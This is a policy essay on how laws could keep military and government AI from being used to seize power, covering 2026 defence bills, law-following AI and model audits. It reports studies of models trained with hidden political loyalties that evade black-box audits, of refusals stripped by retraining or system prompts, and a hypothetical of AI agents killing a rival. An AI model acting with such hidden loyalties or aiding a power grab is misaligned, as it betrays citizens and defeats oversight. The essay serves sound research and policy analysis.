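That regulation was public, and it gave a particular person powers that a court could recognise. NSPM-11, like most such memoranda, states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and part of the policy it ordered is classified. Officials, judges and legislators can't react to the removal of a rule they have never seen. In September 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing new models. Publishing such rules is one of the easiest things a leader can do alone. If the leader later withdraws them, everyone is warned at the same time, which matters if, as Singh argues, people decide whether to resist by guessing what others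 will do.

Leaders can also make rules slower to undo. A president can ask an agency to issue a formal regulation under an existing statute, and repealing it normally requires another public process. Agencies can buy AI systems that refuse certain orders, so a new leader would have to retrain or replace them. Replacing them might take months, and engineers and suppliers would learn of the change.

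### Why a leader might accept limits

The most self-interested reason for a leader to act is fear of the next government. Trump has to consider this because the US Constitution bars him from being elected again and his term ends in January 2029. This fear gives him little reason to rely on an executive order, which his successor could revoke, but it should make him more willing to sign a statute, which his successor would need Congress to repeal. Congress can also give him reason to worry before then. After the November 2026 elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the newly elected Democratic majorities would investigate AI companies' conduct over the previous two years.

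Voters may reward restraint. AFP reported growing public pressure on US lawmakers to curb AI, mostly because of job losses and systems that had escaped their developers' control. A leader can respond to those worries with an accord on company safety without limiting the government's own powers. Electoral pressure would do more to prevent power seizures if voters also asked who commands government AI.

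A president may also set limits on government use of AI to gain trust. Officers may accept autonomous systems more readily if they know the systems will not be used against their own institutions, and allies may share more intelligence under published limits. Vice-President JD Vance called for safeguards on autonomous weapons in a speech at the Air Force Academy shortly before Trump signed NSPM-11, according to ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Limits matter to suppliers too. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon turned to other companies. Horowitz asks what the country gains by losing one of its leading AI developers. A president who set credible limits might have avoided the dispute, but it is hard to make limits credible by presidential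 order, and Nguyen and Horowitz both look to Congress to do so.

### What governors can do

US governors have similar powers on a smaller scale. A governor can forbid the state police to arm drones or use facial recognition on peaceful protesters, and can require a named officer to approve each use of a surveillance system. But most American police work for cities and counties and do not take orders from the governor. Governors can also set conditions for what state agencies buy. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI and draft purchasing rules for it. If states adopted the same conditions, such as complete logs and independent testing, suppliers would have more reason to meet them. The federal government can put pressure on states, however, and Asterisk notes that it has sought to tie infrastructure money to their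 AI laws.

A governor's most direct role in a crisis is commanding the state's National Guard, a reserve military force. A governor can decide which AI systems the Guard uses on state missions, and can refuse a president's request to send troops who would remain under state command. But the federal government supplies most of the Guard's equipment, and federal law lets the president take command of the Guard in certain circumstances. President Trump did so in June 2025, when he sent thousands of California's Guard members to Los Angeles over Governor Newsom's objections. Once troops were under federal command, a governor's rules for military AI would no longer apply to them.

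## What rules can legislatures set for military AI?

Troops under federal command follow Department of Defense rules, and the department wrote its own main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The deputy defence secretary issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Because the directive is policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

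### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department has kept "appropriate" flexible. Nobody has to approve each shot, as long as people have decided how, when and where to use the weapon. An officer who switches on a missile-defence battery and leaves it to fire at incoming missiles has exercised judgment in this sense. The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

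Some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans or results, and the legal review. Some defensive systems don't need this approval, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

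Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the new directive should ensure that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command". That would guard against a malfunctioning machine or a rogue junior officer, but not against the president, who is at the top of the chain of command. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to use AI consistently with the Constitution. If the new directive implemented only the chain-of-command requirement, it would move the armed forces closer to loyalty to the president alone.

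People also disagree about which weapons such rules should cover. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The wider definition would matter in a power seizure, because software could choose whom to detain while ordinary soldiers made the arrests.

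### What the 2026 bills would put into law

The Senate proposal that has advanced furthest is in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA, the annual defence policy law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority agreed to include. The provisions also borrow heavily from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

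Three other Democratic senators also introduced bills. Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, followed in June. The House version of the NDAA, which passed in July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. None of this was law by 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final NDAA.

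The table compares the texts. A dash marks a point that the summaries by MeriTalk and the Arms Control Association don't mention.

| Text | Human control | Termination | Records | Testing | Nuclear launch | Waivers and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.4784, largely following Coons-Reed | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | People can intervene or stop the weapon; manual fail-safe | Target data and the system's logic | Pentagon's test director checks performance in realistic conditions | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | — |
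| Kelly-Subramanyam | "Ultimate human responsibility" | People can intervene or stop the weapon, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Target data, logic and operators' actions, with the same qualifier | Test director certifies unsupervised weapons; retests after major updates | No clause | No waiver; weapons under human supervision need no certificate |
| Schiff (HALO Act) | A "designated commander" has ultimate control | Operators can disable every function; weapon stops if it cannot stay within its limits | Target data, logic and operators' actions, including the commander's | Tests before and after fielding; quarterly cyber tests | No removing people from the president's nuclear decisions | No waiver; exempts unarmed platforms, cyber tools and some defences |
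| Slotkin | A person must authorise lethal strikes | — | — | — | AI may not authorise a launch | — |
| Gillibrand | Restricts fully autonomous weapons; senior approval for "high-consequence actions" | — | — | — | Restricts AI in nuclear use and bans it for nuclear targeting | — |
| House NDAA | — | — | Tracks AI incidents and vulnerabilities | — | — | — |

The nuclear clause in S.4784 is the simplest of these rules and the hardest to reinterpret. Most of the others give the department some discretion. Kelly's bill would require a way to stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that the requirement didn't apply to a weapon it had designed to fly beyond radio range. Schiff's bill has no waiver, but it lets the defence secretary report that a weapon in service doesn't comply and give a legal justification for keeping it.

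*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would write Directive 3000.09 into law, effectively overriding the rewrite Trump ordered. That would be a gain, because a president could no longer abolish the human role by memorandum. But the Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. S.4784 adds some detail, but it also requires weapons to comply with Department of Defense policy, which the department would still write.

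The bill also relies on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to check whether autonomous weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A legislature that wants independent testing has to fund the office responsible for it as well as assign its duties.

### An order to seal the legislature

Most of these rules are meant to prevent accidents and civilian deaths. Senators wrote most of them during the US war with Iran, after a missile strike there had hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed the strike on outdated information in the military's Maven targeting system. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, 2026) also judges Congress's efforts by how well they protect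 civilians, and finds important gaps.

Suppose instead that the weapons work perfectly. A president declares an emergency, announces that armed insurgents have entered the legislature, and orders the general in charge of an autonomous force to seal the building and detain the people on a list. A government lawyer has signed an opinion that the order is legal. The general supports the president and passes the order on.

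Under the current directive, human judgment is present at every level because the president and the general have both exercised it. Senior officials finished their reviews years ago, and those reviews covered the weapon's design rather than this order. S.4784 and the Coons-Reed bill would add a duty to operate weapons in line with the law and the rules of engagement. An officer who doubted the order could cite that duty, but would have to contradict the government's lawyer.

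Slotkin's bill would stop a machine from killing without a person's authorisation. In this case, the general has given it, and sealing a building may not involve a lethal strike. Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve a "high-consequence action". If that term covered a deployment against the legislature, the bill could do more against a general acting alone. It would do much less against a president, who appoints the senior officials.

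The HALO Act gives the clearest legal answer. It bans any use of the department's AI that violates the Constitution or federal law, and it specifically bans using AI to target or track people solely because they have exercised their constitutional rights. Detaining legislators for holding a vote would be hard to reconcile with that. But the bill sets no penalty for breaking the ban, and other clauses would help the plotters. A weapon would need an "independent review" before it attacked new targets or left its assigned area, but the "designated commander" would carry out that review. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who in this case is the general. The bill also requires the review before "taking actions contravening applicable law", which a friendly lawyer could read as permission to break the law once the review is done.

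The HALO Act also exempts unarmed platforms, even from its list of banned uses, so the president could send unarmed robots to block the doors and unarmed drones to follow legislators home. The Senate bills all focus on the Department of Defense, so a president might instead use machines that belong to a federal police agency.

Kelly's bill could do the most good through the operators, because each person who can stop a weapon during a mission has a chance to refuse, as soldiers did in Seoul. The amount of protection depends on the number of operators. If machines replaced the roughly 1,580 troops in Yoon's plan one for one, and each operator supervised 100 machines, the plan would need only 16 operators. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none would refuse is about 44 per cent (0.95¹⁶). A president could also vet 16 people for loyalty. Neither Kelly's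 bill nor Schiff's limits how many machines one person may supervise.

The reporting rules would probably miss the event. Kelly's incident repository would record cases in which a weapon chose targets against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, but these weapons did what their commander intended, and the president can rewrite those rules. The House programme tracks problems with AI systems, and a system that obeyed its orders may not count as a problem. Kelly's bill lets operators report unreliable weapons and poor controls without fear of reprisal, but doesn't mention unlawful orders. Schiff's bill protects reports about civil liberties and breaches of the Act, though it says confidentiality does not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". If that means the reported conduct rather than the reporter's, the most serious reports would not be confidential.

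These bills would do more against a secret loyalty or a hijacking. Kelly's bill requires independent testers to try to manipulate a weapon before it enters service, and Schiff's requires continuous monitoring for interference by unauthorised people. Such tests concentrate on jamming, hacking and false signals, and could miss a secret loyalty that the developer had trained into the system. But a disloyal executive or engineer would have to deceive testers outside the company, and deceive them again after major updates.

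Congress could adapt S.4784 to guard against a president plotting to seize power with fairly small changes. Testers could give each system obviously unlawful orders and report how it responds. The incident repository could cover every armed deployment inside the United States, even when nothing malfunctioned, and each report could go to both parties' committee leaders within hours.

### Limiting how much force one person commands

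The Pentagon is moving towards a more centralised autonomous force. On 30 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by early December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the work. The president can create the command under existing law and has 60 days to tell Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm the four-star officer in charge.

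This doesn't necessarily put every armed drone under one general. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders saying that the commander in each region should build their own mix of systems. Regional commanders might then direct the weapons in operations while the new command shaped how the forces bought, tested and trained with them. But a central command with influence over shared software could still affect weapons it didn't direct.

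Section 917 of S.4784 would create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. A commander who wants more machines in service has a reason to pass them in those tests, so Congress would need to leave final certification to an outside tester. Section 917 is also an obvious place to limit the commander's power, since it would already define that power.

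Legislatures could cap how many armed autonomous systems any one officer may activate. Congress already limits the number of people in the armed services by setting their "end strength" in each NDAA. Machines are harder to count because a small quadcopter is not equivalent to an armed ship, and a software update could quickly make thousands of remotely piloted drones autonomous. A workable cap would have to cover every armed machine capable of autonomous operation, including those with the feature switched off.

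Even a strict cap would not protect a legislature by itself, because a commander may need tens of thousands of drones for a war and a plot like Yoon's would need far fewer. Caps would do more to stop a small group from holding a country after the first night, when it would need machines in every city. According to Singh, coups succeed when plotters convince everyone that the outcome is settled. Caps would also make that harder by splitting the force among several officers.

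A rule requiring several people to authorise a deployment could stop a small operation too. American nuclear missile crews already work under a two-person rule, and many nuclear weapons have locks that open only with the right code. Autonomous weapons could require separate codes from several officials before operating inside the country. But the nuclear rule mainly prevents unauthorised launches, and gives the crew no right to reject a valid order from the president. Officials holding the codes for autonomous weapons would need a legal right to refuse a domestic deployment.

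The people with the codes would also need to be independent. If three people each had an even chance of refusing an unlawful order, and decided separately, all three would obey it only one time in eight. If the president had chosen all three for their loyalty, the second and third might add no protection. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that some lawmakers regard the past year's dismissals of top military leaders as politically motivated. Section 507 of S.4784 deals with notifying Congress when certain generals and admirals are relieved or leave early. Such notices could warn legislators that a president was replacing the people with the codes, but would not stop the replacements.

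South Korea went further when it required the Speaker's approval for soldiers to enter the National Assembly. An American law could give a congressional officer one of the codes for deployments at the Capitol, but the executive would argue that this interferes with the president's command of the military. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one of its chambers a veto over executive action. Giving the code to a judge or a career military officer would raise different legal problems, but it might still allow someone outside the president's circle to refuse a deployment.

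Lawmakers could also limit where AI weapons can operate. Schiff's bill would keep each weapon within a designated area, but the plotting general could designate the Capitol. Congress could instead list forbidden places in law and require manufacturers to program the weapons not to operate there. For years, the Chinese manufacturer DJI used software to keep its commercial drones away from sensitive sites in the United States, including the White House. In January 2025, it replaced most of those blocks with warnings that pilots could dismiss. Congress would need to keep similar limits on military drones from being quietly removed in an update, perhaps by requiring the outside testers to approve any change. Plotters could still seize a broadcaster or arrest legislators at home unless the forbidden area covered much more than the Capitol.

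Buying military AI from several suppliers would make it harder to corrupt the whole force through one company. ARI notes that NSPM-11 already calls for faster purchases of AI models from multiple vendors. However, having multiple vendors helps little if most weapons run the same model. Congress could cap any one supplier's share and require a different company to build a weapon's shutdown system. These rules would help against a president who openly orders the force to help seize power only if at least one supplier's system would refuse the order.

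### Speed, deterrence and China

Commanders have practical reasons to resist such limits. General Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the war with Iran that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk. A battery defending a ship may have only seconds to fire, which is why Kelly's bill protects supervised interceptors and Schiff's exempts urgent defences that are unlikely to hurt anyone. A force divided among several commanders is also harder to coordinate, and machines from different suppliers may not work together.

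Enemy interference with drones' signals creates a harder problem. Under Schiff's bill, a drone that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that a person had already selected. In a war with China, both sides would try to jam each other's signals, so this rule could disable many American drones when commanders most needed them. An enemy could also fake location signals so that a drone's navigation system wrongly placed it in a forbidden area.

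The Senate Armed Services Committee says the current threat environment is the most perilous since the Second World War and names China first among America's adversaries. If China expected American weapons to wait for several approvals, it might be more willing to attack first. Calling on China to adopt the same strict limits does not resolve this concern, because the United States could not easily check what software Chinese drones were running.

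The best reply is to apply the strictest rules only at home. Commanders almost never have to decide within seconds whether to send armed machines into the capital. The main domestic decisions that are that urgent, such as shooting down an incoming missile or a hostile drone, do not require weapons that can attack people on the ground. A rule that covered only those weapons, and only on American territory, would leave commanders in the Pacific free to act quickly. It would still constrain forces that train at home and might one day need to fight there, so Congress would have to allow for exercises and for a real invasion.

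Some limits would also make the force harder for an enemy to defeat. If one officer's credentials could activate every autonomous weapon, China would need to steal only one set. If every weapon relied on one supplier's model, a single flaw could disable the whole force at once. Separate codes and varied suppliers reduce both dangers, though they add delay and expense. Before deciding how many approvals to require, Congress could ask the Pentagon to measure the delay in exercises. It could start with domestic deployments, where a few extra minutes would do the least military harm.

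## Can the law make government AI refuse illegal orders?

Separate codes and approvals put more people between a leader and an armed machine, but the machine still carries out the order once those people agree. Developers could also build the machine, and the software in government offices, to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article, that the law require this of AI agents that exercise government power. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, which no system could do when they wrote the article. Such an agent would serve its principal, the official who gives it instructions, but would refuse to break the law on that official's behalf.

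### Why punishment would not stop an AI henchman

In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered the navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. The majority accused the dissenters of fearmongering with extreme examples.

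The immunity covers only the president. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the members of Seal Team Six would still have a legal duty to refuse, and could go to prison for murder if they obeyed. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". A president could weaken this check by promising pardons, but a pardon would not cover state crimes, and the team would have to trust the promise.

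*Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical case in which the same order goes to AI agents. A president who is losing an election in 2032 secretly instructs military AI agents that specialise in cyber operations. They hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, copying the coding style of foreign hackers to conceal their involvement. The agents have no career or freedom to lose, so the threat of prison cannot deter them.

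O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents AI henchmen. A henchman would break the law whenever its principal stood to gain on balance. It would still avoid many crimes because getting caught would harm its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Prosecutors could not offer it a plea bargain in return for testimony, and its principal might be able to erase its memory.

Civil liability could disappear as well. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the agent's forged note.

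The simplest remedy would be to keep AI agents out of such jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they expect rival states to automate anyway and think governments may need AI to supervise other AI. A ban would be much easier to enforce than a requirement that AI agents follow the law, so a legislature could reasonably start by banning them from prison and police work, then relax the ban once there are good tests of whether they follow the law.

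### What the duty would cover

An AI agent cannot currently break the law, because the law imposes duties only on people and bodies such as companies. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Developers and users would remain responsible for their own conduct. Many crimes also require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether software can have either. Courts could infer intent or knowledge from an agent's instructions and written reasoning. Legislators could instead define offences for agents by what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen.

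The proposal would require agents to obey some laws but not all, giving priority to the Constitution, the central parts of criminal law and the basic rules on civil wrongs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel most strongly about agents that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing or imprisonment. An agent that writes leaflets for a national park could be exempt. They want the limits to come mainly from law rather than a developer's own ethical principles, because elected legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it. Relying on law should also appeal to politicians who distrust the values of AI companies.

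Because immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, O'Keefe and colleagues want the main check to come before an AI agent is deployed. An agency would have to show that the agent had reached a minimum score on an approved test of law-following, and Congress could refuse to fund agents that had not. Unlike the HALO Act's ban on illegal uses, which binds the people who use the Pentagon's AI, this requirement would also govern how developers design the AI.

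Congress could also make any official action by an untested agent void. This would not help the passengers on the bus, but it would help against gradual entrenchment. For example, a newspaper could ask a court to cancel a tax audit that an uncertified agent had ordered.

### When the president's lawyers approve the order

A president who wants to do something illegal can often find a lawyer to call it legal. US presidents have the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and mostly leave this to the Office of Legal Counsel. Its opinions can protect human subordinates from prosecution. In 2009, the Justice Department said it would not prosecute CIA interrogators who had relied in good faith on opinions approving methods such as waterboarding. An AI agent that always deferred to the office would not stop illegal orders from a president who controlled the office.

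An agent that relied only on its own reading of the law could also be dangerous, because it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it in thousands of cases at once. The best alternative that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. Federal judges already do this when they apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled. In making its prediction, the agent would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. It would give an opinion from the president's lawyers only as much weight as a court would.

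Predicting how courts would rule works badly for rules that courts rarely get to apply, including many limits on a president's military and emergency powers. Congress could reduce the need for interpretation in these areas by naming forbidden acts in the statute, such as detaining legislators to prevent a vote. The prediction test would also make judges more powerful, since a single ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

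A president would probably argue that the requirement intrudes on the executive's power to interpret the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress has good answers, but worry because the Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power. Congress would have a stronger legal case if it made the requirement a condition of funding, because it does not have to fund AI agents at all.

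### How sure must the agent be, and what should it do next?

An agent that refused every order that might be illegal would be useless, so O'Keefe and colleagues would let it take some legal risk, but they don't say how much. The limit should depend on how serious the harm would be and whether it could be undone. The agent should refuse to carry out a strike if there is even a modest chance that it would be murder, but it should not refuse an order just because the order relies on a doubtful reading of a filing deadline.

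Needless refusals are a serious problem even for an accurate system. Suppose agents in a large department receive a million instructions a day, of which 100 are illegal. If they refuse 99 per cent of the illegal instructions and only 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones, they will refuse 99 illegal instructions and about 1,000 lawful ones. Officials would soon treat refusals as faults and demand a way round them. An agent should therefore refuse outright only for a short list of grave acts, and send other doubtful orders to a human lawyer.

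After refusing an order, the agent should stop, record the order and its reasons for refusing, and send both to a named person. It should not sabotage the task or quietly do it badly, because nobody could then tell a refusal from a malfunction. If the named person is free to say no, involving them restores some of the protection that Korean officers provided in 2024. The software around the agent must not treat the refusal as an error and automatically resend the instruction, because the agent may comply on a later attempt.

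Soldiers have reason to complain about refusals today. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The best model answered two-thirds of the questions, the worst answered 1.5 per cent, and one refused 98.2 per cent outright. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. The results still help explain why an army might want a model that never refuses, which is the goal FitzGerald and colleagues recommend. However, a model trained never to refuse might also carry out an order to arrest the opposition.

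### A narrower rule

Forethought suggests a more modest minimum requirement that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. It would interfere with far less daily work than a general duty to follow the law, and politicians who disagree about almost everything else might accept it. It would also reduce the temptation to remove every limit because a few were annoying.

It is hard to decide what undermines the constitutional order. Yoon said he was declaring martial law to protect it. A list of prohibited acts would be harder to twist than the general phrase, and could include stopping a legislature from meeting, altering a vote count, or holding someone after a court has ordered their release. But a list would miss a leader who weakens opponents through hundreds of selective tax audits, each too small to count as an attack on the constitution. The broader duty to refuse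 illegal orders could cover the audits that were illegal.

Neither rule helps much once a leader has changed the law. A president whose party controls the legislature could legalise a purge of the civil service, and law-following agents would then carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in an autocracy such agents could become tools of repression. Today's models may also be too deferential to bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that they refused 75.4 per cent of requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model might have refused to help legislators reach the chamber on the night Yoon's decree banned the National Assembly's activities. Designers would need to make models put the constitution above any decree.

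The narrow rule could first appear in a model specification, the document in which a developer states how its model should behave. OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws in its specification, and Anthropic has said in its own that models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. However, a developer might train a separate model for government, and the public specification need not apply to it. Forethought wants specifications written for government use, with agreed answers for many borderline cases. Legislators could require agencies to publish the parts that deal with elections, courts and the use of force at home, so that the opposition would notice if a later version left them out.

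### Do today's models refuse?

Models usually refuse flagrantly illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts seeking violations of the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, but the framework calls such refusals fragile. Real conflicts also involve many choices that are not so clearly forbidden, so *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) follows models through a series of military decisions.

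Requests for help in taking power get a much weaker response. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, wrote 576 requests in which a user wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take power from another party. They sent them to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, and had another AI model judge the answers. On average, the models refused:

- 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense;
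- 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power;
- 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else.

For that last group, refusals rose with the stakes, from 13.8 per cent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. The models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates also varied by model, from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent across all the requests, including a control set that shifted no power.

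These were not tests of illegal orders, because the requests named no method. Many had a lawful answer, so refusing would sometimes have been the wrong response. Each model received each request once, in a single message, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could matter in an automated government, where many orders would arrive through other AI agents.

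Models do worse when an illegal act is hidden in ordinary work. Aithos, a non-profit, tested whether 12 leading models complied with EU data protection and AI law while doing tasks in simulated businesses, where they could send emails and manage customer records. Mitchell (2026), in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*, reports that every model failed core checks and that some broke the law in up to 93 per cent of the scenarios tested. Aithos's own report, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, adds that businesses could not fix this by telling the model to comply. Breaking privacy law for an employer is very different from helping with a coup, but a power seizure would also involve routine office work, such as compiling addresses or matching phone records, which an agent might do without objection.

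A certification test should therefore check what agents do, as well as what they say when asked about an obvious crime. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a possible model. It compares an agent's actions with a checklist based on the text of EU law, and part of the test is secret so that developers cannot train for it.

### Could a leader remove the refusals?

A new set of instructions may be enough to change how a model behaves. *AuAu* (2026) measured authoritarian tendencies in 17 models, using questionnaires, imaginary decisions and realistic tasks. A simple system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, greatly increased those tendencies in all but two. In a government department, the government is the operator, so it controls those instructions. *The Dictatorship Eval* asks whether testers should treat an official as a normal user or as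 someone extremely determined to get round a model's limits. For certification, they should assume the official is that determined, since a leader planning a seizure would have expert staff and plenty of time.

Retraining a model has a larger effect. FitzGerald and colleagues modified a military model, raising the share of the veterans' questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points, with an average relative decrease of 2 per cent in performance on other military tasks. A government with its own copy of a model could probably remove many refusals in the same way, without asking the developer.

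The law can make it slower and more visible to remove an AI's refusal to follow illegal orders, but it cannot make the refusal permanent. Congress could require a new test after every change to a model or its standing instructions, and ban the use of any version that had not passed. An independent body could hold the approved copy, and the computers that run government AI agents could check each version against it before starting. A president could still order engineers to bypass this check. Congress should therefore make bypassing it a crime, so that engineers who obeyed would risk prison, and should protect engineers who refuse.

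### What an audit for secret loyalties can find

A system with a secret loyalty could pass every test of refusal, because its training would make it behave normally until the right situation arose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models to see whether auditors could detect them. They trained three sizes of a small, openly available model to encourage harmful acts that favoured one politician, but only with a certain kind of user. In new conversations with that kind of user, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. In similar conversations with other kinds of user, they showed it at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

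The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five methods, including direct questioning, and never confirmed a loyalty when they did not know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the trigger. When they knew the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty in five of 30 attempts (17 per cent) on one model, and many other tests still found nothing. An automated auditing system was no more dependable. Even when it was given both the politician's name and the trigger, its scores did not consistently separate the mid-sized model with the loyalty from the normal version, and normal models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

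Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model picked out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. This check depends on auditors seeing all the data the developer used, and a chief executive who had planted a loyalty in the model could give them a copy with the suspicious examples removed. Auditors may also do better if they can examine a model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which researchers uncovered hidden aims that way, under controlled conditions.

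The models were small and the loyalty was narrow, so the detection rates are a poor guide to the largest systems. A broader loyalty might be easier to detect because it appears more often, or harder because it takes subtler forms. Still, the experiment shows that a clean result from questioning alone should not reassure a legislature. An agency can refuse a system if auditors find a loyalty, but finding none means little unless the auditors also had access to the training data, the model itself and reliable records of who had changed it. Legislators can write that access into purchasing rules before the government signs a contract, when the supplier still has a reason to agree.

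## What laws could stop AI being turned on a country's own people?

An AI system that passes every audit and refuses every illegal order will still carry out lawful ones, so people's protection depends heavily on what the law lets their government do to them. In the United States, agencies can buy records of where people go, a president can send soldiers into cities on vaguely defined grounds, and an emergency can continue after both chambers of Congress have voted to end it. Congress passed most of the laws that allow these things when doing them on a large scale took many people.

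### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to conduct one. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to location records held by phone companies. In June 2026, it held in Chatrie v. United States that demanding a user's location history from Google is also a search, even if the history covers only a short period, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

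In both cases, the government had demanded the records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither ruling settled whether an agency may buy them instead. Government lawyers say it may. Critics call this the data broker loophole. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) traces it to a 1986 statute that stops phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. The statute does not cover data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, because hardly any existed at the time. A phone company can therefore sell records to a broker, which can sell them to the FBI.

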